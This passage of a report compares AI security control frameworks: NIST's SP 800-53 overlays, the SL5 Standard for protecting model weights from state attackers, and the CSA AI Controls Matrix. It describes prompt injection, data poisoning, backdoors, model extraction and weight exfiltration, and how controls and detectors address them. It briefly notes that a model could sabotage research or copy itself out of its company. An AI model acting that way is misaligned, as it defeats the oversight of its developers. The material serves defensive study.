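| SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration | No | Information that leaks out through use of the model |
| SI-3(8) Detect Unauthorized Commands | No | Commands hidden in input data |
| SI-4(2) Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | Yes | Signs of poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information |

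NIST adds discussion to all eleven controls without changing their requirements. The discussion is only advice, which limits what the overlay can enforce. The advice is often mild. For AC-6, CM-2 and RA-5, NIST advises organisations only to "consider" the main measures, so an organisation that considered separate accounts and decided against them would have followed the advice.

The example for SA-15(1) is firmer than the others, because NIST does not expect an organisation to deploy a model that fails its quality metrics, which can include resistance to known types of attack. This is the closest the examples come to testing the model itself for poisoning. But the organisation chooses the metrics, and could choose ones that a model with a backdoor would pass.

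It makes sense to start with the controls' discussion sections because NIST can revise advice more easily than requirements when attacks change. The template also allows changes to requirements, which the finished overlays may use. But Pillitteri and Vassilev wanted guidelines that assessors could apply consistently, so the overlays will need to fill in parameters in more than one of every eleven examples.

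In SC-7(10), NIST misses an opportunity to propose how often to test for exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of information. The enhancement requires the tests but leaves their frequency blank. NIST says in the discussion that the frequency may depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

The same example shows how broadly NIST is willing to apply an existing control. Security teams normally use SC-7(10) to stop people from sending confidential files out of the network. The outline also applies it to information that leaves through ordinary use of the model, as when an attacker learns about the training data from a long series of permitted queries. The purpose is still to keep information in, but the usual tools may not help because no file crosses the boundary and each answer may look harmless.

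SI-3(8) is harder to adapt to AI. NIST wants the system to check incoming data for commands, as websites check for SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form. This is practical for sensor readings, which have a known format, but it would be much harder for a language model, because an ordinary English sentence can work as a command.

The attack identifiers are also imprecise. NIST's added discussion for SI-4(2) mentions poisoning and evasion, but the entry lists only the identifier for model extraction, in which an attacker works out a model's internals by querying it. An organisation searching the outline for the evasion identifier would therefore miss this control. SC-5(3), on denial of service, also lists only the model extraction identifier. None of the eleven entries has the identifier for backdoor poisoning.

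### The 48 controls still to come

NIST names another 48 controls and enhancements that the predictive AI overlay may include, but doesn't say how it would tailor them. Fourteen are in the SI family, eight in SA and six in SC, and the rest are in eight others (CM, PT, CA, AC, AU, PE, SR and RA). With the worked examples, the overlay has 59 candidates, and NIST says the list is incomplete.

NIST's list includes four controls from PT, the family on personal information, which SAFE-AI's list of a hundred omits. These suit the recruitment use case because CVs are full of personal information. SAFE-AI also omits SA-11, on testing by developers, from which NIST has chosen three enhancements, including penetration testing. NIST includes two supply chain controls, while SAFE-AI has nine. Neither list includes any incident response controls.

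Some of the candidate controls fit AI very well. SI-19(6), for example, covers differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Machine learning researchers use differential privacy against attacks on training data, and the control was in the catalogue before NIST began work on the overlays.

Other controls fit one use case but not the other. SI-10(5) restricts input to trusted sources and approved formats. That works for a company's own sensors, but an employer cannot accept CVs only from people it already trusts. SA-17(3) calls for a formal demonstration that a system matches its specification, but a trained model's behaviour is rarely fully specified.

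AU-2, on event logging, is among the 48. NIST has not yet shown how it would fill in the blanks, so the overlay could require a record of every input to the model or leave that choice to the organisation, as the catalogue does now.

### Generative AI, agents and developers

Generative AI was the first use case in the webinar, but predictive AI comes first in the outline. As a result, NIST has not yet shown any controls tailored to prompt injection, an attack on generative AI.

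The generative use case covers employees who use a language model for tasks such as summarising documents and analysing data. Pillitteri and Vassilev divide it by where the model runs and where its information comes from. Every version uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents relevant to a question and passes them to the model. These documents may come from the organisation's own files, the web or both. The source affects security because outsiders can plant instructions in web pages.

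The agent overlays are for systems that pursue a goal by making decisions and taking actions with limited human supervision. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, cites the concept paper's example of an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries and streamlines workflows. An injected instruction is more dangerous in such a system because the agent may carry it out with whatever permissions it has. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* also describes a multi-agent version, in which agents coordinate with each other. Each agent may then act on text that another has produced, so an injected instruction could spread between them.

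Some of the predictive overlay would carry over. Its discussion of AC-6 already includes AI agents among the identities that should have only the rights they need. However, the overlays take their attacks from AI 100-2, and in November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor to it, SP 2400-102. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately, and comments are open until 18 December. The overlay project still refers to the 2025 edition of AI 100-2. Once the successor is final, NIST may have to recheck the identifiers in the eleven examples, but it will have a much better starting point for 8605D.

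The developer overlay is for organisations that build models. NIST says it will map SP 800-53 to two other documents if resources allow. SP 800-218A sets out secure development practices for generative AI and large general-purpose models, and identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security. AI 800-1, a draft, covers the risk that people will misuse such models.

SP 800-53's security controls look harder to apply to the misuse of a model than to the protection of its weights. The controls protect an organisation's systems and information, which covers much of what a developer must do to protect its weights. When a customer uses a model to plan a crime, the developer's systems may be working as intended and the victim may be someone else. Access controls can determine who the customers are, but an organisation would have to read the catalogue very broadly to find a control on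 what the model should refuse to do.

### Comments on the overlays

NIST asked reviewers of the outline whether the overlay had gaps, including any that would need controls or enhancements not in SP 800-53. It also asked for views on the assumption of a moderate baseline and for other ways to identify the controls an organisation already has. Reviewers could reply at the workshop, by email or in the Slack channel, and NIST promised to consider replies for the first draft if they arrived by 13 February 2026.

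The project's web page includes neither the comments nor a response to them. People join the Slack channel by request, and NIST does not treat opinions expressed there as official records. The outline addresses the baseline only in a footnote, where NIST says it will revisit the assumption based on feedback. Outsiders will probably have to wait for the draft to learn whether reviewers persuaded NIST to change that assumption.

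The closest public evidence comes from a separate request for information on the security of AI agents, which NIST issued in January 2026 and closed on 9 March. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, summarised more than 80 substantive replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Most commonly, respondents, including Amazon, Microsoft and the trade association USTelecom, said that NIST should extend its existing frameworks, including SP 800-53, with overlays or similar additions for agents. The replies strongly support NIST's general approach, though many came from companies that would have to pay for a new framework.

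Even with agreement on where to put the additions, it is unclear how many are needed. Several respondents, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, in the form of an ordinary program that blocks forbidden actions regardless of the model's output. Others cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Existing controls on access and information flow could probably accommodate an external enforcement layer, with new parameter values or an enhancement to make it explicit.

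Incident response may need more work. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that current federal definitions of an incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions. *Security considerations for artificial intelligence agents*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes the related argument that access controls leave some risk that an organisation can deal with only while the agent is running. The foundation also proposed a standard format for reporting incidents and near misses, including injected-instruction attacks that the defences contained. Both points would fit naturally in the incident response family, which is missing from the outline.

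In a reply about agents, ACT, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to write guidance that only companies with the resources of the largest cloud providers could follow. Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but do not think it is a major problem at present. It could become one for the overlays, because they assume the moderate baseline is already in place. A small company would need to implement all 287 of its controls and enhancements before starting on the additions for AI.

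The overlays are voluntary, and NIST lets organisations adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a NIST standard stays voluntary in practice. They expect courts to use it as a measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to write it into their terms. A court might then have to decide whether a company was careless in deciding against a separate account for its training pipeline, which AC-6 suggests.

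## The SL5 Standard: existing families against state attackers

NIST warns that its baselines do not address skilled attackers who pursue a target for a long time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses the most capable of these attackers, hacking operations backed by major states. The draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, is an overlay on SP 800-53 and keeps its control families. Because it demands far more than an ordinary baseline, it shows how far the wording of the existing controls can be extended.

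The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025. It draws on security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The Task Force wants leading AI companies to be able to reach "Security Level 5" by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore covers what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

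### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), introduced the levels and defined each by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
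| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

SL5 has a more cautious definition than the lower levels. As *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restates the definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It then rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. A safeguard against a method generally belongs to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could feasibly use that method.

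RAND chose its own headings, such as weight security and AI model resilience, because it thought AI-specific categories would be clearer than those of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk. It also said that its lists of safeguards were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Thiergart and colleagues set out to write a standard, and they returned to NIST's headings. RAND considered only the theft of weights and left out data poisoning, but their SL5 draft covers the integrity and availability of AI systems as well as their confidentiality.

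### The attackers and their targets

The draft's threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack, and they can use infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades. They may recruit insiders, tamper with hardware before delivery, enter buildings, break into networks, read the signals that equipment leaks or feed the AI system harmful data.

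The SL5 Standard is mainly for a company close to automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, and expect rival states to want those models badly. They call the models that need this level of protection "covered models". Their list of assets to protect also includes research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, inputs that an attacker could poison, and outputs that an attacker could use to train an imitation.

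A covered model could itself be a threat, by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a kind of insider threat and say that defences against states would cover much of it, but this version of the standard has no measures specific to threats from models.

### 43 controls in ten families

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing an overlay. SP 800-53 is well tested, and high-security organisations usually choose it. Organisations that already use it can adopt an overlay more easily than a new catalogue. An overlay also shows only what SL5 changes.

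| Family | Controls | Main subjects in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 11 | Isolation of model weights, encryption between sites |
| SR | 9 | Suppliers, tampering, counterfeit hardware |
| SA | 5 | Contracts with chip makers, screening of developers |
| SI | 5 | Harmful input data, signed code and firmware |
| AC | 4 | Two-person approval, screening of outside data |
| PE | 3 | Escorts, double-door entrances, electromagnetic emissions |
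| PS | 3 | Vetting and agreements with staff |
| CM | 1 | A list of permitted software |
| IA | 1 | Proof of identity for AI chips |
| PM | 1 | An insider threat programme |
| **Total** | **43** | |

Of the 43 entries, 22 are base controls and 21 are enhancements. A web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated on 4 June 2026, gives the same total and is still version 0.1. One entry, SR-13 on keeping an inventory of suppliers, comes from SP 800-161 rather than SP 800-53. SP 800-161 is NIST's guide to supply chain risk and has its own additions to the SR family.

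The draft fills in parameters for 19 of the 43 controls, compared with one of the eleven examples in NIST's outline. It is less specific in SA and SR, where ten of the fourteen entries do little more than refer to SP 800-161. One of the ten is SA-11, which covers testing by developers and could have required a search for backdoors in a trained model. Its guidance is about hardware, such as spotting counterfeit parts and checking where components came from. No other control in the draft requires a finished model to pass a backdoor test.

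The other ten families, including incident response and logging, have no entries. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so a company that implemented only the 43 controls would be far from SL5. They plan to build the full overlay on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline.

### SC-7(10): limiting what leaves the weight enclaves

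At SL5, a company would do its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Parts of this network, called weight enclaves, would hold the covered models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, such as those that train and run them. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave. Researchers, and AI models carrying out experiments, would mostly work elsewhere on the network and send requests to the enclaves.

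Thiergart and colleagues use SC-7(10), the control on exfiltration that NIST also tailored for predictive AI, to prevent theft of the weights. Many of the techniques in NIST's discussion, such as looking for unusual traffic, work only if the defender recognises the theft. The SL5 draft adds hardware that limits how fast any data can leave, even when nobody notices the attack. RAND already had a similar measure at SL4.

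The limit works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief who had the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy them. At ten kilobytes per second, it would take more than six years, but everyone using the model would have to share about 1,700 words of plain English per second.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within a low limit, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted disks. That could rule out training one model across several sites, because each enclave must be in a single facility and enclaves may not have direct network links.

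The SL5 Standard does not set the limit, which depends on the size of the model and the attackers a company expects, and lists the figure among its open questions. One company could therefore choose a limit that delays theft for years and another a limit that delays it for weeks, and both could show an assessor a working device. The standard also leaves the frequency of exfiltration tests blank, as NIST did.

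A bandwidth limit also does not protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable research method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Other controls in the SL5 draft, such as staff vetting, have to protect the research on its list of assets.

### IA-3: from network devices to AI accelerators

IA-3 requires an organisation to identify and authenticate the devices it specifies before they connect. NIST's examples of how to do this are network addresses and the login protocols of local networks. The SL5 draft specifies the AI accelerators inside weight enclaves. Accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run models, so they fit the control's wording as devices.

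This control was written to keep unknown devices off a network, but its guidance extends it to deciding whether a chip can be trusted with secrets. Accelerators should be able to check one another's identity without relying on the host, the ordinary computer each is attached to. They should also support remote attestation, in which a chip records what firmware it loaded at start-up, signs the record with a key held in its hardware and sends it to whoever is about to supply data. The recipient can then tell which chip sent the record and whether that chip is running approved firmware.

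It is unclear how much of this an assessor could enforce, because it is not in the parameter values. Thiergart and colleagues call it "supplemental guidance", though they write some of it as firm requirements. An accelerator with an ordinary digital certificate might satisfy the completed text of IA-3 without supporting attestation.

Companies also cannot yet buy accelerators that meet all the draft's requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and commercial chip makers do not claim that their chips withstand physical attack. Chip makers must add the missing protections before they finalise a design, so the draft uses SA-4, the control on acquisition, to put them into purchase contracts early. The draft also leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

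### AC-4(15): poisoned data as "unsanctioned information"

AC-4(15) applies when information moves between parts of a system with different security rules. The organisation must examine the information for anything "unsanctioned" and block what it finds. NIST leaves the organisation to define "unsanctioned", and gives as examples malicious code and information that should not leave its source network.

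Thiergart and colleagues fill the blank with adversarial content, which they define as poisoning attempts, jailbreak attempts (prompts for misuse) and adversarial examples (the altered inputs of evasion attacks). The control then covers anything a model might take in, including training data, prompts, code, images and sound.

Three other controls support it. AC-4 requires all outside data to stay in a staging area, physically separate from internal systems, until it passes screening. AC-4(9) requires people to review data that the automated screening has quarantined. SI-3 now counts adversarial content as malicious code, so its rules on updates, alerts and false alarms apply to that content.

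The wording of the original requirement doesn't have to change for any of this, but the new meaning is much harder to satisfy than NIST's examples. A scanner can compare a file with known malicious programs, and a document can carry a label showing where it may go, but a poisoned training example may have nothing comparable to identify it.

Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of adversarial content an open research problem and say that the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A company could therefore include AC-4(15) in its security plan, with every blank filled in, and still have no mechanism that does what the control requires.

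An assessor could still check that there is a staging area that data cannot bypass, a detector that screens every file, and records of what happened to the files it flagged. The assessor could also plant known attacks and count how many the detector caught. These checks would not show how well the detector would do against a new attack designed by people who had studied the detector. Thiergart and colleagues offer no agreed test and list the testing and certification of detectors as an open question.

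Human review would not catch poisoned data that the detector missed. According to the overview, outside data stays in the staging area until it has been through both automated detection and human review. Under AC-4(9), however, people review only data that the detector has flagged or could not process clearly, and reviewing a sample of that data may be enough.

Even so, the written control has some use before the mechanism exists, because it requires a company to build the staging area and fund research on detection. Under a related control, SI-3(10), the company keeps samples of the attacks it catches and records which version of the detector screened each dataset, so that it can rescreen old data when a better detector arrives. If the new detector finds poison, the company will know which data to distrust, but any model already trained on it may still have a backdoor.

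### Facility requirements outside the families

Thiergart and colleagues cover building construction in a separate section because they found no direct equivalent in SP 800-53. They base that section on ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for handling highly classified information.

Every system that can reach covered models must be in a "Red Zone", a space whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and wireless devices are banned. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is left out when the room is empty, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away.

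The existing families cover physical security, and the draft uses three PE controls, on unescorted visitors, double-door entrances and electromagnetic emissions. SP 800-53 lacks detailed building specifications. PE-19(1), for instance, only requires organisations to follow national policy on emissions. This gap has little to do with AI, since a vault for military plans would need the same walls. AI does differ from older systems in the behaviour of a trained model, but Thiergart and colleagues found existing controls for this whose wording they could use.

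A company that adopts the government's specifications still lacks the government's powers. Under ICD 705 as adapted here, a company's own security chief certifies its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that offers any real assurance compared with government accreditation. Vetting has the same weakness, because the existing clearance process belongs to the government. For PS-3, the control on screening staff, they propose a private version of the US security clearance form, with rescreening every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive. They doubt that this is enough against a state, because a private employer can use only the records it may lawfully see.

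### Cost and feasibility

Many people in the field doubt that meeting such a standard is feasible or worthwhile. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* reports that some think AI systems cannot be protected from sophisticated states at all, while others think protection would slow research too much. Brundage finds these doubts reasonable, because attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once. He notes that Stuxnet, the attack that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost around a billion dollars, which is also the upper limit in the SL5 threat model. He argues that protection is hard but sometimes worth the effort, and that model weights are a good thing to focus on.

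RAND's reasons for concentrating on weights support him. Weights are large, and few people need to read them directly, so a company can put them behind an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND considered a model's architecture much harder to protect, because it is small and many engineers have to know it. The argument is weaker for the SL5 Standard as a whole, because its list of assets also includes research.

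The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closing the gaps in weight security would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, though companies could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated. It also says that some developers have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment.

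The isolated network may cost a company more than the buildings, because the company could not sell public access to a model on a network without outside connections. RAND assumed that leading models would normally be available online. Thiergart and colleagues' answer to this problem depends on their forecast that using models for internal research will become more valuable than selling access. If most of a company's income still came from customers, it would have to keep its best model off the market or protect it less well.

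Some supporters of SL5 want the government to share the cost. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that threats from states exceed what any one company can handle, and call for public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Their support is not fully independent, since the SL5 draft thanks three of them for their contributions and some work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers. Sella Nevo, who was also the first author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and proposes a national effort to reach the level.

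AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety practices, judged that the companies did not seem to be on track for SL5. It also complained that OpenAI's "High" security standard was too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company met it, and did not specify which attackers it was meant to stop. A published overlay would help because it specifies the attackers and the controls, although its unfilled blanks would still leave room for argument.

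The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* largely agrees about the lack of progress, saying that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches that level. Thiergart now runs Security Level 5, a separate organisation that grew out of the project. The organisation is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The prototypes could show whether researchers can work productively under a bandwidth limit, but they will not settle whether a detector can recognise a poisoned dataset made by a state.

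## The AI Controls Matrix: adding a family for the model

MITRE, NIST and the SL5 Task Force all put their AI material into existing families. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body that publishes cloud security guidance, kept its old families but added one for the model. Its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) has 247 controls in 18 domains, the CSA's word for families. Seventeen domains come from an older catalogue for cloud services. The eighteenth, Model Security (MDS), has 13 controls and has been in the matrix since the first edition of July 2025. The CSA released the current edition, version 1.1, in June 2026.

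The new domain holds only a third of the controls the CSA added. The other 27 are in the existing domains, including most of the controls on prompts, training data and agents.

### The parent catalogue

The AICM extends the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), which the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) first published in 2010. Cloud providers use the CCM to assess their own security, and customers use it to compare providers and settle who is responsible for what (Skoutaris, 2025, *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1*). The current version, released in January 2026, has 207 controls in 17 domains (CSA, 2026, *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1*).

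Many of the domains resemble NIST's families. Logging and Monitoring (LOG) largely matches AU, and the supply chain domain (STA) largely matches SR. Other domains group controls differently. Identity and Access Management (IAM) combines two NIST families, while encryption, which NIST puts in SC, has its own domain. There is also a domain on interoperability and portability, a concern for cloud customers who may want to move their data elsewhere.

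In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) points out that the AICM contains all of the current CCM, so a company that already uses the CCM can extend its existing work to AI. She advises companies to choose controls based on their role and systems, whereas NIST's baselines start from an impact level.

The AICM is a spreadsheet, and its columns sort the controls in ways that the domains do not. Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, describes five sets of columns:

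- whether a control is specific to AI, specific to the cloud or relevant to both
- who owns it
- which layer of the technology it protects, from the building to the data
- which of six life-cycle stages it applies to, from preparation to retirement
- which of nine threats it addresses, such as data poisoning and model theft

### Five roles

An AI service in the cloud usually involves several companies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles:

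- A model provider develops, trains and distributes models, including fine-tuned ones.
- An orchestrated service provider runs the platform that connects models to a company's other systems.
- An application provider builds the product that people use.
- An AI customer uses any of these services.
- A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure underneath.

One company can have several roles. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model and sells a chatbot built on it would be both a model provider and an application provider.

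The CSA publishes separate guidelines for each role. This goes further than SAFE-AI, which leaves each agency to divide the work with its provider.

AIS-09, on input validation, shows how the division works. Its text, which is the same for everyone, requires checking input for hostile patterns and blocking or changing it where necessary. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has auditors look for defences inside or around the model against a wide range of attacks, including ones in several languages and ones hidden in images. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) has auditors check that the customer's defences suit its own use of the model. Both also call for regular red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, though a small firm that only buys a chatbot would find this hard to arrange.

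The roles therefore overlap considerably for AIS-09, but they are more distinct for AIS-11, which covers security boundaries for agents. For AIS-11, auditors examine how a model provider's model refuses unsafe requests, and whether a customer trains its staff and has a process for approving agent tools.

The guidelines do not settle every case. STA-05 requires companies to establish who owns each control in the matrix, and auditors check that a model provider has recorded which controls it runs, which it inherits and which belong to its customers.

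### The thirteen model controls

The table lists each MDS control and the roles that have implementation guidance for it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). "Platform" means the orchestrated service provider.

| Control | What it requires | Roles with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| MDS-01 Training Pipeline Security | Protection for the programs and data flows that train the model | Model, cloud |
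| MDS-02 Model Artifact Scanning | Scans of model files at each life-cycle step and handover | Model, application |
| MDS-03 Model Documentation | A process for writing, approving and updating documentation | Model, application |
| MDS-04 Model Documentation Requirements | A minimum content for that documentation | Model |
| MDS-05 Model Documentation Validation | Checks that the documentation matches the current model | Model, platform, application |
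| MDS-06 Adversarial Attack Analysis | An assessment of the attacks each model faces | Model, application |
| MDS-07 Model Hardening | Measures against the attacks identified | Model |
| MDS-08 Model Integrity Checks | Comparison of model files with stored checksums | Model, platform, application |
| MDS-09 Model Signing | Digital signatures on models, and checks of those signatures | Model, platform, application, cloud |
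| MDS-10 Model Continuous Monitoring | A watch for sudden changes in performance | Model, application |
| MDS-11 Model Failure | Plans for the failure of a model or its servers | All five |
| MDS-12 Open Model Risk Assessment | A review of the risks of openly available models | Platform, application, customer |
| MDS-13 Secure Model Format | File formats that are safe to load | Model, platform, application |

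Only MDS-04 and MDS-07 are the responsibility of the model provider alone. The CSA's reason for MDS-07 is that hardening a model usually involves further training, which requires access to its weights.

Three of the thirteen controls concern documentation. MDS-04's guidance lists twelve subjects to cover, including the model's intended use, training data, known weaknesses and change history. This information helps a company that receives a model from someone else but does little to stop an attack.

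The controls vary in how much they specify. Eight of them require an organisation to define and implement its own processes or measures, so the organisation decides most of the content, much as it does when filling in the blanks in SP 800-53. Unlike SP 800-53, however, these controls don't give an auditor a completed text to test against. MDS-08, MDS-09 and MDS-13 are more specific. MDS-13, for example, addresses file formats that can carry code that runs when someone opens the model. The guidance recommends a format from the safetensors project, which avoids this.

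Tests of a model's behaviour fit naturally under MDS-06, whereas SAFE-AI had to spread them over controls written for malicious code and system monitoring. The model provider tests each model with known attack techniques, and auditors check that the provider has considered how someone could poison the data. But neither the control nor its guidance mentions searching for backdoor triggers. Under MDS-02, the provider scans a model after training for anything harmful that the data or environment introduced. The guidance sensibly advises providers to find out which attacks scanners have been shown to detect in model files, since a backdoor in the weights is hard to scan for.

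The guidelines contain some mistakes. The implementation guidelines mark MDS-12 as not applicable to model providers, but the auditing guidelines list six things for auditors to check at a model provider. For MDS-13, the auditing guidelines for model providers are actually written for platform providers.

### MDS-09 in full

MDS-09 requires organisations to sign models cryptographically and to verify the signature whenever a model changes owner or someone loads it from storage. The purpose is to establish where a model came from and who owns it.

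To sign a model, the provider computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with its private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from the provider and that the file has not changed since. This is stronger than the checksums in MDS-08, because an attacker who can reach both the model and its stored checksum can replace both, but cannot forge a signature without the private key.

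Four roles share responsibility for the control. The model provider signs the model, and the platform, application and cloud providers must check signatures on models they receive or move. AI customers have no responsibility for it, presumably because most never handle the model file.

As worded, the control applies at several stages of the life cycle. Signing comes at the end of development, before release. Verification continues throughout deployment and delivery, at each later handover and each time a server loads the model. MDS-08, by contrast, can be satisfied with one comparison a year if the risk is low and the model stays where it is.

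An auditor examines the documented signing process and how the provider protects its private keys and distributes its public keys. The auditor also looks for a record of the algorithms used, signatures on every version and checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and verification before any deployment or distribution. The implementation guidelines suggest an automatic check at loading time and a log of every verification and change of ownership as further evidence.

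The audit steps for MDS-09 are narrower than the control itself. The control requires a new check if a server restarts and reloads its weights, but the listed steps only cover verification before deployment. A provider could pass the audit without checking a model again once it was in service.

MDS-09's counterpart in SP 800-53 is CM-14, which covers signed components, but MDS-09 explicitly applies the requirement to models. A signature still cannot show that the model was clean when the provider signed it.

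### The 27 controls outside the model domain

The AICM has 40 controls that its parent lacks, 13 in MDS and 27 elsewhere. The control numbers show which families 26 of the 27 belong to. The last is probably in Threat and Vulnerability Management (TVM). Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* maps an earlier edition, which already had controls up to TVM-13.

| Domain | Number | Additions |
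|---|---|---|
| AIS Application and Interface Security | 7 | Input validation, output validation, agent boundaries, source code management, sandboxing, cache protection, prompt differentiation (AIS-09 to AIS-15) |
| GRC Governance, Risk and Compliance | 7 | Acceptable use, impact assessment, bias and fairness, ethics committee, two on explainability, human supervision (GRC-09 to GRC-15) |
| DSP Data Security and Privacy | 5 | Data provenance, data poisoning, privacy technologies, data integrity, data relevance (DSP-20 to DSP-24) |
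| IAM Identity and Access Management | 3 | Need to know, changes to model output, agents' access to tools (IAM-16 to IAM-18) |
| HRS Human Resources | 2 | AI training for staff, staff use of AI (HRS-14 and HRS-15) |
| LOG Logging and Monitoring | 2 | Model inputs, model outputs (LOG-15 and LOG-16) |
| TVM Threat and Vulnerability Management | 1 (probable) | |

AU-2 lets an organisation choose not to log prompts, but LOG-15 requires it to log and monitor all inputs to a model, including both their content and details such as the time and the user. This creates a privacy problem because people type confidential information into chatbots. One audit step warns against recording sensitive or proprietary information without an explicit need, which is hard to reconcile with logging the content of every input.

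AIS-15 addresses prompt injection by requiring mechanisms that let a model "clearly distinguish" a user's instructions from the developer's instructions and from data. Auditors look at how the provider marks the different kinds of text, how it trains the model to follow the markings, and what red teams found when they tried to confuse the model. Establishing that the model can clearly tell the kinds of text apart is much harder than confirming that the mechanisms exist, because attacks reported to NIST adapt to a model's defences and usually get past them. AIS-15 still addresses prompt injection more directly than anything in NIST's worked examples so far.

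Five new controls address training data. DSP-21 requires measures to prevent poisoning and detect it continuously, and its audit steps include checks on data sources, limits on who can change a dataset and automated searches for anomalies. DSP-24 requires training data to be relevant to the model's purpose. Its audit steps mostly cover quality and bias, so it does more for accuracy and fairness than for security.

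At least five of the governance additions also go beyond security as SP 800-53 defines it. Fairness, ethics committees, explainability and human supervision are part of what Catteddu calls trustworthy AI. The figure of 40 is therefore too high as a count of the security controls that AI requires.

The line between AI controls and ordinary ones is also unclear. The AICM adds AIS-12, on managing source code, to the CCM, but any software company could use it. Bregkou, comparing the AICM with another catalogue, AIUC-1, counts STA-09 among the AICM's AI-specific additions. STA-09 requires a bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a service, and *CSA STAR v4.1 Explained* (Somody, 2026) includes it among the new controls in the CCM itself.

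Some of the AICM's additions have probably moved into its parent already. In 2025 the AICM had 243 controls and its parent had 197, the figure in Open Security Architecture's *CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4*. In 2026 the parent grew by ten controls and the AICM by only four. The simplest explanation is that the AICM already had about six of the controls the parent gained. An AI control can become part of ordinary cloud security within a year, and the move is easier when the control already sits in a domain that both matrices share.

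### STAR for AI

A company can use the AICM privately, but the CSA has also built a public assurance scheme on it. The scheme extends STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk), a programme the CSA started for cloud providers in 2011. Providers that take part appear in a public registry, where customers can read their assessments.

STAR for AI has two levels. At Level 1, a company answers the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about the AICM's controls, and submits it to the registry. The AI-CAIQ has 320 questions, compared with 283 in the version for cloud services. At Level 2, an outside auditor assesses the company and certifies it.

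A Level 1 entry shows only how a company has assessed itself. The CSA provides rules on ownership and evidence for the answers, and a buyer can send the same questions to several suppliers and compare the replies. Level 2 gives more assurance, but the CSA asks auditors to use professional judgement because the technology changes quickly. Two auditors could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a provider's hardening measures under MDS-07 are good enough.

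NIST's overlays have no certificate of their own, so a company that wants to show customers that it protects its models has a practical reason to choose the AICM, whatever the merits of a separate model domain.

### For and against a separate model family

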